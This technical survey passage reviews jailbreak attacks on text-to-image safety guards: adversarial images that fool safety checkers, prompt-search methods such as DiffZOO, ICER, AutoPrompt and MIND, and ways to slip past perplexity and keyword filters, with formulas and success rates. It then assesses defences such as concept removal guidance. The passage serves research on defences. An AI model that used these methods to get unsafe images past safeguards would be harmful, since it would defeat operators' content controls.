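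$$\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{\cos(I, C_i) > T_i\}\,\cos(I, C_i)$$

where $I$ is the checker's embedding of the generated image, $C_i$ is its embedding of a forbidden concept and $T_i$ is the threshold for that concept. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for concepts above their threshold and 0 for the rest, so the search works only on the concepts that would still trigger the checker. A limit on the size of the changes keeps the photograph looking much the same.

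This attack requires the checker's embeddings and thresholds, which are public for Stable Diffusion. It doesn't make the model produce nudity. Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) point out in *Mind the Trojan Horse* that the text still has to do that.

Yang and colleagues made about 60 altered pictures of synthetic people and had human evaluators judge the results, since a checker can't be used to count the unsafe images it misses. When they paired the pictures with an ordinary explicit prompt, 78.69% of single images passed Stable Diffusion's checker and showed unsafe content. When they used adversarial prompts instead, to get past the word filter as well, the rate was 75.52%. The pictures worked much less well against checkers they had not been optimised for. Even with four images per attempt, they succeeded 30.91% of the time against MHSC and 20% against Q16. The experiment did not test SLD or negative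 prompts.

*Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not require knowledge of the checker. The attack alters a harmless picture so that its embedding moves towards an unsafe target but away from concepts that checkers commonly block. These aims conflict because an image that matches the target more closely is also easier to detect. The attacker does most of the optimisation on a public encoder, then refines the picture with a limited number of queries to the real system. *Mirage* reports high success rates against three different checkers on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Kandinsky 2.2, but does not test negative guidance.

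### What an "MMA-Diffusion" score measures

Later papers on guarding models use the name MMA-Diffusion for the text prompts alone. *Decoupled Safety Control* tests on 1,000 selected prompts, in line with other recent evaluations, and generates images from text only. Choi and colleagues call the attack multimodal, but they too use it as a set of prompts for text-to-image models.

Scores labelled "MMA-Diffusion" in these papers therefore measure how a guard handles a fixed set of prompts optimised against a text encoder. They don't cover multimodal attacks, so a guard could score very well and still fail when a user uploads a picture.

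### Altered pictures in editing models

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2024) used images in *AdvI2I* because adversarial prompts are easy to detect. A filter that rejects improbable text reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 98% to 6% and MMA-Diffusion's from 100% to 6%. A keyword filter stopped every MMA-Diffusion prompt, even though the attack is designed to avoid listed words. The two teams may have used different lists, and a prompt that avoids one list can easily contain words from another. When Zeng and colleagues removed more keywords from the prompts, the success rate without a filter fell to 64%, and a language model used as a filter reduced it to 2%.

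Rejecting adversarial prompts seems to work much better than cleaning them up. In a test described in the supplement to *MMA-Diffusion*, a language model deleted everything that was not a dictionary word, but 870 of 1,000 cleaned prompts still produced unsafe images.

AdvI2I avoids text filters by leaving the instruction harmless and altering the picture. It computes a concept vector $\hat{c}$ in the same way as Ring-A-Bell, but from pairs of editing instructions. It then trains a small network $g$ to alter pictures, using the loss

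$$\lVert f(g(x),\,\tau(p)) - f(x,\,\tau(p) + \alpha\hat{c}) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the latent that the editing model produces from a picture and a text embedding, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the concept. Minimising the loss trains the network to alter a picture so that editing it with a harmless instruction has the same effect as editing the original with an unsafe instruction. Once trained, the network can alter new pictures without a fresh search. For nudity, it succeeded on 68.5% of pictures outside its training set with one editing model and 76% with the other.

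The researchers tested the attack with negative guidance switched on. They used InstructPix2Pix, which edits images by following written instructions, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that fills in a marked area of an image.

| Editing model and concept | No guard | SLD | Negative prompt | Safety checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix, nudity | 81.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 18.0% |
| InstructPix2Pix, violence | 80.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 32.5% |
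| Fill-in model, nudity | 82.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 10.5% |
| Fill-in model, violence | 81.0% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 31.5% |

Negative guidance made almost no difference, with reductions of 2 to 7.5 percentage points, even though the attack had not been optimised against it. The altered picture may already lead the network towards the unwanted content, so that the unsafe text barely changes the network's predictions and leaves little to subtract. The researchers didn't measure those predictions.

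The safety checker was far more effective until the researchers adapted the attack to it. They added a loss term that makes the output look less like the checker's forbidden concepts. For nudity, this raised the attack's success rate under the checker from 18% to 70.5% on InstructPix2Pix and from 10.5% to 72% on the fill-in model. An attacker facing both safeguards would mainly have to get past the checker.

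Zeng and colleagues also adapted MMA-Diffusion as a baseline, combining its adversarial prompts with altered images. This comes closer to a multimodal test of negative guidance than the usual MMA-Diffusion scores. On InstructPix2Pix, the combined attack's success rate for nudity was 68.5% with no defense, 62% with SLD and 66% with a negative prompt. On the inpainting model, the corresponding rates were 42%, 37% and 39.5%.

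These tests used weaker guards than the strongest available. The unsafe text was a single word, "nudity" or "violence", and the researchers didn't report results for SLD Strong or Max. They say they adjusted SLD because even Medium spoiled harmless edits. But the settings they list match Medium except for a warm-up of 7 steps instead of 10, which should, if anything, make the guard slightly stronger.

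The high rates for nudity also depend on the source photographs and on what counted as a success. Most of the photographs came from a collection of "sexy" pictures, and a bare male chest was enough to count. A much simpler attack, which used only the model's image encoder and decoder, reached 41.5% on the fill-in model. The main attack also allowed large changes, of up to a quarter of each pixel's full range. With half that limit, it still succeeded 76.5% of the time on InstructPix2Pix without a guard and 70.5% with SLD. These choices make the absolute rates hard to interpret, but they don't explain why the checker blocked so many more images than negative guidance did.

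### Reference pictures as prompts

An IP-Adapter is an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion take a picture as a prompt. An image encoder converts the picture into a list of features, which enter the image network through their own cross-attention layers. The user sets a weight for how strongly the picture influences the output.

Chen and colleagues altered harmless paintings so that the encoder would give them nearly the same features as an explicit picture:

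$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;\text{dist}\left(f(x_{\text{adv}}),\,f(x_{\text{unsafe}})\right)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the image encoder, and a tight limit keeps the altered painting close to the original. The attacker needs the encoder, which is usually public, but does not need the image network.

This scenario is unusual because the person using the generator is innocent. The attacker posts altered pictures online, and people who download them to use as style references unexpectedly get nudity. Blocking the output doesn't fully solve the problem, because these users then get no picture and may blame the service.

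On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one type of IP-Adapter and no guard, NudeNet found nudity at these rates:

| Weight of the picture | Harmless painting | Altered painting | Explicit picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.6% | 76.0% | 90.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 83.1% | 98.8% |
| 1.00 | 0.4% | 81.4% | 99.2% |

The altered paintings were nearly as effective as the explicit pictures they imitated. Other models were somewhat more resistant, but at full weight the rate was at least 54.1% on all five models the team tested for this task.

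They then tested the same model with a negative prompt, with SLD, and with a version of ESD that leaves the cross-attention layers unedited. All three reduced nudity. SLD reduced it most, but its images followed harmless reference pictures less closely than those made with the negative prompt or ESD, especially at SLD's Strong and Max settings. Negative guidance did better here than in AdvI2I, but the two teams used different models, and Chen and colleagues plot the rates under these defences without giving exact figures.

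Under every guard except SLD Max, nudity increased noticeably as the picture's weight went up. The researchers find this unsurprising for negative guidance, because a heavier picture weakens the effect of all text, including the text that describes what to avoid. ESD uses no such text at generation time, yet it weakened in the same way, so they conclude that this version of ESD had not erased nudity from the model as a whole. SLD Max may have resisted the attack because it partly ignored the picture, which would defeat the purpose of uploading one.

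Chen and colleagues also replaced the image encoder, where the unwanted content enters, with one trained to give altered pictures nearly the same features as the originals. This balanced safety and faithfulness better than SLD did and about as well as ESD and the negative prompt. Its protection also depended much less on the picture's weight, and it gave innocent users images closer to what they wanted. They caution that other kinds of alteration may still get past the new encoder.

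### Pictures against weight-edited models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, attacked models that are meant to have forgotten a concept. Their method, RECALL, leaves the text prompt unchanged and optimises an accompanying picture. The attacker needs white-box access to the guarded model and one reference picture that shows the concept. The software adds noise to the reference and to the picture under construction, and adjusts the latter until the model makes the same noise prediction for both:

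$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{ref},t},\,t,\,\tau(p)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{adv},t},\,t,\,\tau(p)) \rVert^2$$

This attack takes both predictions from the guarded model, whereas P4D compares a guarded model with an unguarded one. The attack's objective has no term for negative guidance, and the paper defines the target as a model that developers have updated to suppress a concept.

Liu and colleagues tested ten methods of removing concepts on four tasks and report that RECALL consistently beat earlier attacks. They argue that defences trained against adversarial prompts, such as AdvUnlearn, can remain vulnerable to adversarial images. This is plausible because training against altered text does not expose a model to altered images.

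Some of the content that RECALL recovers may come from the attacker's picture and not from the edited weights, so it is less clear that the attack brings back the model's own "memory", as the title suggests. The starting picture already contains a faint copy of the reference image, and the attack mixes in a little more during the search. An unsafe output from RECALL is therefore weaker evidence that the model retains the concept than one from text alone, though for an operator who accepts uploads it is a failure either way.

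## Query-only attacks and tests on public image services

Query-only attacks use only the pictures and refusals that a service returns. The attacker usually tries many prompts, runs a detector such as NudeNet or Q16 on the pictures, and then modifies the prompts that came closest to producing the target content. Researchers have tested several such attacks on SLD, but none of the studies described here tested one on an ordinary negative prompt.

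### Swapping words

*DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) begins with an ordinary prompt and replaces some of its words. For each word, it stores a probability of replacement and a probability for each of 20 substitutes that a language model suggests. It samples prompts from these probabilities, sends them to the guarded model and scores the images.

A white-box attack would use a gradient to adjust the probabilities. DiffZOO estimates one by moving a probability $z$ slightly up and slightly down and comparing the results:

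$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \approx \frac{L(z+\delta) - L(z-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

$L$ measures how far the detector is from classifying the image as inappropriate. If $L$ is lower after the upward move, the software raises the probability.

The team tested the attack on 100 nudity prompts and 100 violence prompts. They also tested a simpler version that replaces words at random and tries as many prompts as the full attack.

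| Guard | Nudity, no attack | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, random swaps | Nudity, DiffZOO | Violence, no attack | Violence, random swaps | Violence, DiffZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Medium | 41% | 63% | 48% | 59% | 1% | 90% | 100% |
| SLD Strong | 27% | 68% | 55% | 65% | 2% | 95% | 100% |
| SLD Max | 8% | 23% | 35% | 39% | 16% | 72% | 90% |
| ESD | 9% | 36% | 39% | 52% | 11% | 62% | 85% |

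Random swaps accounted for most of the attack's success. Against SLD Max, the estimated gradient added only four points for nudity, while the average running time rose from about 2 hours to 40 hours. One possible reason for the small gain is that the software changes each probability by only about 0.00001, which would almost never change the words it samples. Comparing the results may therefore give little information about which way to adjust the probabilities. Dang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.5 points over Ring-A-Bell for nudity, but that figure is the gain over random swaps. Across all six guards they tested, their results show an average gain over Ring-A-Bell of about 9.7 points.

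The violence results are less convincing. The search stops when Q16 flags an image, and Q16 is also the measure of success, so the method selects images that trigger Q16 whether or not a person would call them violent. Dang and colleagues used a strict threshold to reduce false alarms. But without an attack, SLD Max let through more violence than SLD Medium. This is the reverse of what Schramowski and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues had found, and it suggests that something other than the strength of the guard affected the scores.

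### Prompts written by language models

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new prompts similar to a few examples. If the resulting image is unsafe, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, so later prompts build on earlier successes. The most effective version replaces an example only if the new prompt scores higher with the detectors.

They ran this version for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting examples. On average, 85.2% of the prompts produced an unsafe image with no guard, 79.4% with SLD Weak, 90.8% with Medium, 84.6% with Strong and 41.0% with Max. The language model could keep writing whatever prompts worked, and only 30.8% of its prompts for SLD Medium were distinct, so the 90.8% partly counts the same success many times. With another language model, the rate was much lower against Strong (55.0%) but similar against Max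 (38.0%).

Developers use this kind of search too. Amazon (2025) adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models before release, starting from prompts that human testers had found. The company also used it to look for harmless requests that its models wrongly refused.

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICER, which uses a stricter standard for success, since the image must be unsafe and also resemble what the original prompt asked for. A language model rewrites each prompt after seeing three earlier rewrites. The software tracks how often each stored rewrite has led to a success, and favours those with good records while still sometimes choosing newer ones.

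The researchers tested ICER on 466 nudity prompts and 216 violence prompts that all six of their guarded models had handled safely. On the nudity prompts, ICER defeated SLD Max 57.37% of the time, ESD 48.71%, RECE 29.62%, and AdvUnlearn 17.60%. ESD and RECE are weight-edited models, and AdvUnlearn was trained against adversarial prompts. These rates count only images that matched the original request. Without that requirement, the rate against SLD Max was 80.19%.

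Repeated attempts also raise the success rate here. The nudity search ran for 2,000 rounds, or about four per starting prompt, with five rewrites in each round and up to three test images per rewrite. In a single pass through the prompts, a language model with three fixed examples defeated SLD Max 34.76% of the time and ESD 15.24% of the time. Adding the memory of past successes raised these rates to 38.41% and 24.25%. The much higher final rates came from the longer search, which gave the memory more time to grow.

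*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to add a short ending to a harmless prompt. The software builds each ending one token at a time. It scores tokens higher if they make the guarded model's image look more like a set of unsafe images and match a list of unsafe words, and it penalises improbable text and banned words. The best endings are used to train the language model, which can then write endings for new prompts without another search.

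They tested AutoPrompt on prompts that the guard in question had previously handled safely, and rejected any adversarial prompt that contained a banned word.

| Attack | SLD Max, nudity | ESD, nudity | SLD Max, violence | ESD, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffZOO | 39% | 52% | 90% | 85% |
| ICER | 57.37% | 48.71% | 44.91% | 61.73% |
| AutoPrompt, with word filter | 70.5% | 61.5% | 20.66% | 73.81% |

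The rows use different prompts and detector thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. In both the ICER and AutoPrompt results, though, SLD Max was weaker than ESD against nudity and stronger against violence. ICER's comparison is fairer because it used the same starting prompts for both guards. AutoPrompt was not the strongest attack in every test. With the same word filter, P4D's combined versions reached 30.99% against SLD Max for violence, about ten points more than AutoPrompt.

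### Why fluent prompts matter

A prompt's fluency doesn't affect negative guidance, but it matters because an operator can place a text filter in front of the image model. Such filters often measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. The filter that Zeng and colleagues tried stopped most Ring-A-Bell prompts.

Language models write prompts that pass this kind of check. Liu and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 167 for AutoPrompt, compared with 2,776 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 4,599 for P4D and 11,646 for Ring-A-Bell. In one test, their word filter blocked about 2% of AutoPrompt's prompts, but 87% of those it wrote without its penalty for banned words. With the same filter in place, Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded against SLD Max 2.5% of the time.

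A stricter perplexity filter wouldn't solve the problem. Using a different measure of perplexity, the ICER team found an average of about 820 for their own prompts and 3,030 for the original I2P prompts, which people had written for Stable Diffusion. Real users often write comma-separated lists of styles and details, so a filter strict enough to stop ICER's prompts would also reject many of theirs.

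The white-box attacks P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk show that guidance can fail, but a service with a good text filter might block many of their prompts before they reach the image model. Attacks such as ICER and AutoPrompt suggest that filtering out gibberish prompts wouldn't be enough to make SLD safe.

### Early tests on closed services

The first tests on public services are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2023, Hsu and colleagues tried Ring-A-Bell prompts on four services and measured the average number of tokens they had to change per prompt to get the content they wanted.

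| Service | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.33 | 0 |

These numbers measure effort, not how often attempts succeeded. For nudity on the first three services, the researchers changed more than twice as many tokens as the generated prompts contained, so much of the final wording must have been their own. Hsu and colleagues attribute DALL·E 2's resistance partly to OpenAI's removal of adult content from the training data.

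In 2024, Chin and colleagues took P4D prompts that had defeated all four of their guarded models and tested them on three other models without further optimisation. The prompts produced nudity 56.14% of the time on SDXL, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 refused some of the prompts, and most of the pictures it did return contained no nudity. SDXL's weights are public, although the paper calls all three models closed.

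The ICER team later retested P4D with a larger set of prompts and found success rates of 94.49% on SDXL, 22.43% on Midjourney and 10.67% on DALL·E 3. Anyone can download SDXL, so new filters from a provider are unlikely to explain the rise from 56% to 94%. The choice of prompts or detector probably explains most of it. The fall on Midjourney is much smaller, so it isn't good evidence that Midjourney had become safer.

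ICER's own prompts succeeded more often, at 41.35% on Midjourney and 35.58% on DALL·E 3. The paper reports 128 prompts in total, but these percentages correspond to 43 and 37 successes out of 104. If the other 24 prompts failed, the rates would be about 34% and 29%, still well above P4D's.

*DiffZOO* reports rates for nudity of 55% on stability.ai and 65% on DALL·E 2 under "online services", but neither figure measures the safeguards of a live service. According to its appendix, query limits and refusals led the team to run an older open version of Stability's software and a public re-creation of DALL·E 2 instead.

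### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, MIND, that makes more use of each failed attempt. It distinguishes between a written refusal, a black or blurred image, a harmless version of the requested picture, and an unsafe picture of something else. MIND gradually forms a guess from these results about which safeguards the service has, and a language model uses that guess to rewrite the prompt.

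They tried 95 nudity prompts from I2P on three closed models, running MIND with each of two language models.

| Image model | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | MIND, lower result | MIND, higher result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.5 (Alibaba) | 1.05% | 30.53% | 77.89% | 91.58% |
| Seedream-5.0 (ByteDance) | 8.42% | 32.63% | 73.68% | 86.32% |
| Gemini-3-pro (Google) | 13.68% | 22.11% | 61.05% | 70.52% |

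All three services would have looked fairly safe if tested with Ring-A-Bell alone. MIND's results are much worse for them, though its prompts benefited from feedback from the system under attack.

Attackers may not need an automated search. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) describes five kinds of simple rewording in ordinary language. With 150 attempts for each kind, the success rates on Gemini ranged from 50% to 71.33%. The study covers unsafe images in general, not only nudity, so these rates aren't comparable with MIND's figures for nudity.

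### Guidance in a deployed product

None of these success rates shows whether a service uses negative guidance. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a related method. When the company's racy-content classifier detects a "racy" image, the system resubmits the prompt with a special flag that makes the sampler steer away from images the classifier would detect.

DALL·E 3 guides sampling with a classifier that OpenAI trained on images, whereas a negative prompt relies on fixed text. The guidance can therefore respond to what is in the picture even if the user's wording is unusual. In principle, a classifier could also supply the probability needed for exact negation, although OpenAI doesn't describe the formula it used.

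The extra guidance starts only after a detection, so an image that the first check misses gets no correction. On a set of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the best version of OpenAI's classifier detected 78.1% of them. In another test, it flagged about 10% of harmless images.

OpenAI introduced this guidance to deal with innocent prompts that occasionally led to suggestive pictures, especially of women, rather than deliberate evasion. The guidance could "nudge" these borderline cases towards something more appropriate. On prompts chosen to provoke such accidents, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% in the launch version. That figure covers the whole product, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from guidance.

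DALL·E 3 also had filtered training data, refusals by ChatGPT, a prompt classifier, blocklists, automatic prompt rewriting and a check on finished images. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested an attack on this product and lists the last five as its safeguards, but omits the guidance and the filtered training data. Even researchers who consult a provider's documentation can therefore have an incomplete picture of what they are attacking. The system card is from 2023 and covers one product, so it doesn't show what other companies do or what OpenAI does in newer models.

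### What an outside test can establish

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, write the problem as a formula. Let $h_k(x)$ be 1 if filter $k$ rejects prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The user sees only

$$h(x) = \max_k h_k(x)$$

which is 1 if any filter objects. A refusal doesn't reveal which filter was responsible or how many would have objected. Their attack guesses the answer with stand-ins for common filters, but a guess that helps to find a working prompt needn't be a correct account of the service.

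Guidance is harder still to observe, because it changes the picture without rejecting anything. Suppose a share $a$ of adversarial prompts gets past the text checks, a share $b$ of those leads to an unsafe image, and the final check misses a share $c$ of the unsafe images. The success rate is then

$$\text{ASR} = a \times b \times c$$

Guidance mainly affects $b$. A rate of 9% could mean that the text checks pass 10% of prompts, 90% of those produce unsafe images and the final check catches none. It could also mean that the text checks pass every prompt, 10% produce unsafe images and the final check misses 90% of them. Guidance might be nearly useless in the first service and very effective in the second, but an outsider would measure 9% in both.

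A successful attack shows that the system as a whole failed for that prompt on that occasion. If the provider has confirmed that negative guidance was active, it also shows that guidance did not prevent the image. A refusal before generation provides no evidence about guidance, because guidance was never applied. A picture of a clothed person in response to a request for nudity is better evidence that guidance worked, but filtered training data, edited weights or a rewritten prompt could have the same effect.

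Isolating the effect of guidance requires switching it on and off without changing the rest of the system. An outsider can't do this on a closed service, but Yang and colleagues came close by combining safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives success rates for nudity, again with two language models for MIND.

| Safeguards | MMA-Diffusion | MIND with Vicuna | MIND with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
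| Text classifier | 42.11% | 80% | 88.42% |
| Built-in image filter | 49.47% | 89.47% | 86.32% |
| SLD | 35.79% | 55.79% | 51.58% |
| ESD | 20% | 36.84% | 36.84% |
| SLD and image filter | 35.79% | 57.89% | 46.32% |
| SLD, image filter and text classifier | 4.21% | 24.21% | 18.95% |

SLD alone stopped more attacks than either filter alone, and adding it to the image filter cut MIND's success rate by more than 30 percentage points. So SLD can add substantial protection when combined with other safeguards, even though about half of the attacks get past it on its own. ESD alone stopped more attacks than SLD alone, but the team didn't test ESD in combination.

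Adding the image filter to SLD helped much less. It made no difference for the MMA-Diffusion prompts, although the filter alone had stopped about half of them. SLD may have already removed the most explicit images, leaving milder ones that the filter tends to miss. The text classifier worked better with SLD, probably because it examines the prompt and so makes different mistakes.

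## Experiments that change the guidance itself

Researchers usually test new forms of negative guidance on previously collected sets of adversarial prompts. The results also help show whether older forms failed because of the guidance's direction, strength or timing. For example, if changing only the strength stops most of the prompts, the old direction must have been good enough for those prompts.

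### A learned embedding in place of words

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes an experiment that changed only the description of the unwanted content. The researchers started with Stable Diffusion models they had fine-tuned with DUO, which uses pairs of unsafe and safe images to train a model to prefer the safe ones. Words such as "nudity" have little effect on these models, so SLD has little to subtract. The researchers therefore replaced SLD's unsafe text with an embedding that still affected the models strongly.

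They found this embedding with Concept Inversion, the attack that Pham and colleagues had used to bring erased concepts back. The software generated 77 explicit images with ordinary Stable Diffusion, then looked for the embedding that best helped the DUO model remove noise from them. An attacker would put this embedding in a prompt, but here SLD steered away from it, with its other settings at Medium. The search took about 15 minutes per model on one graphics card.

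The method assumes that the fine-tuned model still contains the concept. Pham and colleagues had tested whether this kind of search can produce a concept that a model never learned. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data, and the search worked much worse for the missing digit. A successful search is therefore reasonable evidence that the model retained the concept.

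The table shows the share of prompts that did not produce unsafe images, so higher is safer. The nudity test used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and the violence test used 150 especially violent prompts from I2P.

| DUO fine-tuning | Nudity, DUO alone | Nudity, SLD's words | Nudity, learned embedding | Violence, DUO alone | Violence, SLD's words | Violence, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
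| Lightest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 18.7% | 58.0% | 76.0% |
| Light | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% | 61.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Heavy | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Heaviest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 60.7% | 56.0% | 62.0% |

At the lightest setting, adding SLD with its usual words stopped only four more nudity prompts than DUO alone, while SLD with the learned embedding stopped 47 more. The strength rule was the same in both cases, so the usual words explain the weaker result.

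The swap also changed the pictures more. Similarity to the original model's pictures, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.78 with the words to 0.71 with the embedding. Some loss is unavoidable if the original pictures were unsafe. But DUO alone at the heavy setting stopped 92.6% of the prompts with a similarity of 0.70, so heavier fine-tuning would have achieved almost the same result. The swap's advantage is clearer at the light setting, where it stopped 98.9% of the prompts, more than DUO alone did at any setting.

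These experiments all used DUO models, and DUO had already made the words less effective, so the results can't show how much the same swap would help an unedited model. At its lightest setting, DUO stopped only 19% of the violent prompts, so that model was probably still close to the original. SLD's words worked fairly well there, raising the figure to 58%, and the embedding raised it to 76%. On an unedited model, the embedding might therefore improve on the words, but by much less than the jump from 48% to 94% suggests.

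The learned embeddings also seem to work on other versions of the model. An embedding learned on the heavy model stopped 90.5% of nudity prompts when the researchers used it with SLD on the lightest one. In one published example, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an unsafe image when they used that embedding as a prompt. Pham and colleagues also found that embeddings learned on edited models worked on the original. These results make the swap plausible for an unedited model, since SLD needs an embedding that the network responds to.

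A learned embedding is still one fixed description, though. An attacker with access to the model could repeat Pham and colleagues' attack on negative prompts after a learned embedding replaces the prompt, because the attack's search doesn't require the guard's embedding to correspond to a word.

The researchers made the same replacement in SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embedding. SAFREE takes the embeddings of a list of unsafe phrases, checks which tokens in the prompt lie close to combinations of them, and moves those tokens away. On the lightest DUO model, SAFREE stopped 57% of nudity prompts with its usual phrases and 95% with the learned embedding. On the heavy model, the usual phrases lowered the figure from 93% to 84%, while the learned embedding raised it to 97%.

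### Other words on an unedited model

Choi and colleagues tried different unsafe words on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their usual list had seven terms, including "Nudity", "Erotic Art" and "Sexual Acts". They had chosen these terms by scoring candidates against P4D and MMA-Diffusion images, although they also used both sets to test their guards. To see how much the choice mattered, they repeated the tests with eight words about nudity and sexuality generated by the language model Grok.

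The new words made little difference when used in a negative prompt. The attack success rate fell from 33.8% to 33.1% on P4D and from 45.3% to 42.3% on MMA-Diffusion. SAFREE was more sensitive to the choice of words on P4D, where 52.9% of prompts succeeded with its original 17 phrases, 42.3% with the seven chosen terms and 38.4% with Grok's words. On MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE's rate was between 57% and 61% with all three lists.

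So for a negative prompt on an unedited model, one sensible list of sexual terms may work about as well as another. This suggests that an operator can't fix a negative prompt simply by adding synonyms. A learned embedding might still work much better, by capturing a description that no ordinary word expresses.

### Correcting only the surplus

Choi and colleagues' own method, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), keeps the direction of ordinary negative guidance but changes its strength. At each step, it estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present and makes no correction if the estimate is below a threshold.

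The estimate starts from the average log-probability that an image made from the user's prompt shows the concept. Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison of how probable the image is with the unsafe text and with no text. For a diffusion model, the comparison can be written, apart from weights that depend on the step, as a difference between squared distances:

$$\lVert \epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S\rVert^2$$

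The first term measures how much the user's prompt changes the noise prediction, and the second measures how far the resulting prediction is from the one for the unsafe text. The estimate is therefore high when the prompt has a strong effect similar to that of the unsafe text. CRG adds the average from earlier steps and gives the current step extra weight, because the current prediction also provides a rough forecast of the finished picture.

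If the total $CP$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, CRG finds the smallest change to the prediction that would bring it back down to $\tau$. It then multiplies that change by a constant $\lambda_0$:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_p - \lambda_0\,\frac{CP - \tau}{k\,\lVert \epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing\rVert^2}\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The constant $k$ sets the weight of the current step. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team used $k = 16$, $\tau = 30$ and $\lambda_0 = 1.8$.

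A latent with two elements shows what this does. Suppose the prediction is (0, 0) with no text, (1, 0) with the unsafe text and (1.2, 1.2) with the user's prompt. The example ignores earlier steps and sets the threshold to zero. The squared distance from the prediction with the user's prompt is 2.88 to the no-text prediction and 1.48 to the unsafe one. The difference is 1.4, and the smallest sufficient correction is half of that, 0.7. Multiplying it by 1.8 gives 1.26, and subtracting that from the first element changes the prediction to (−0.06, 1.2).

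If the prompt's first number were 2.0, the correction would grow to 2.7, whereas SLD's correction without momentum would stop at 1. CRG can therefore handle a prompt that is too strong for a capped correction. But the second number stays at 1.2 in both cases, because the unsafe text has no effect on it. CRG changes the size and timing of the correction but can't fix its direction.

CRG depends heavily on its multiplier, $\lambda_0$. The smallest correction in the example leaves 0.5 in the first element, half of what the unsafe text would produce. When Choi and colleagues lowered $\lambda_0$ from 1.8 to 1.4, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 14.1% on P4D and from 16.4% to 41.7% on MMA-Diffusion. CRG's results therefore depend both on the presence estimate and on correcting much more than the derivation requires.

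The table gives attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the FID on ordinary captions. It compares the images with those of the unguarded model, so a lower number means the guard changed harmless pictures less.

| Guard | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | Change to harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| SAFREE | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 55.79 |
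| Negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 55.97 |
| CRG | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.05 |

The negative prompt and CRG used the same words, so the fall from 33.8% to 2.6% on P4D is good evidence that the negative prompt's fixed strength was more of a problem than its fixed description. For most of the P4D prompts that got past the negative prompt, the words gave a usable direction, but the guidance was too weak or came at the wrong steps.

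An operator could also make the fixed push stronger. When Choi and colleagues tried this, fewer attacks succeeded, but harmless images matched their captions less well. CRG had a better trade-off across the settings they tested. With its threshold at zero, it changed harmless images about as much as the negative prompt did (an FID of 52), but only 2.1% of P4D prompts and 7.9% of MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded.

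The 2.6% is probably somewhat too low, because the team had used P4D images to choose the words and compared CRG's settings on the test prompts. With Grok's words, which were chosen without P4D images, CRG's rate was 5.3% on P4D and 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion. The improvement on P4D is still large, but it is more modest on MMA-Diffusion, where the negative prompt's rate with the same words was 42.3%.

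### A fairer look at Dynamic Negative Guidance

Dynamic Negative Guidance, the odds-weighted rule of Koulischer and colleagues, starts with an assumed probability that the concept is present, set to 10% in Choi and colleagues' tests. At each step, it updates this probability by comparing how well the prompt alone and the prompt plus the concept explain how the image has developed so far. The odds then set the strength of the push. CRG instead increases its push in proportion to the surplus, which avoids the extreme weights that odds produce when the probability is close to 1.

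The original rule uses the prediction for the concept alone in place of the prediction for the prompt and concept combined. This gave limited gains in experiments by Choi and colleagues, who also tested their own version, which adds the separate effects of the prompt and the concept instead.

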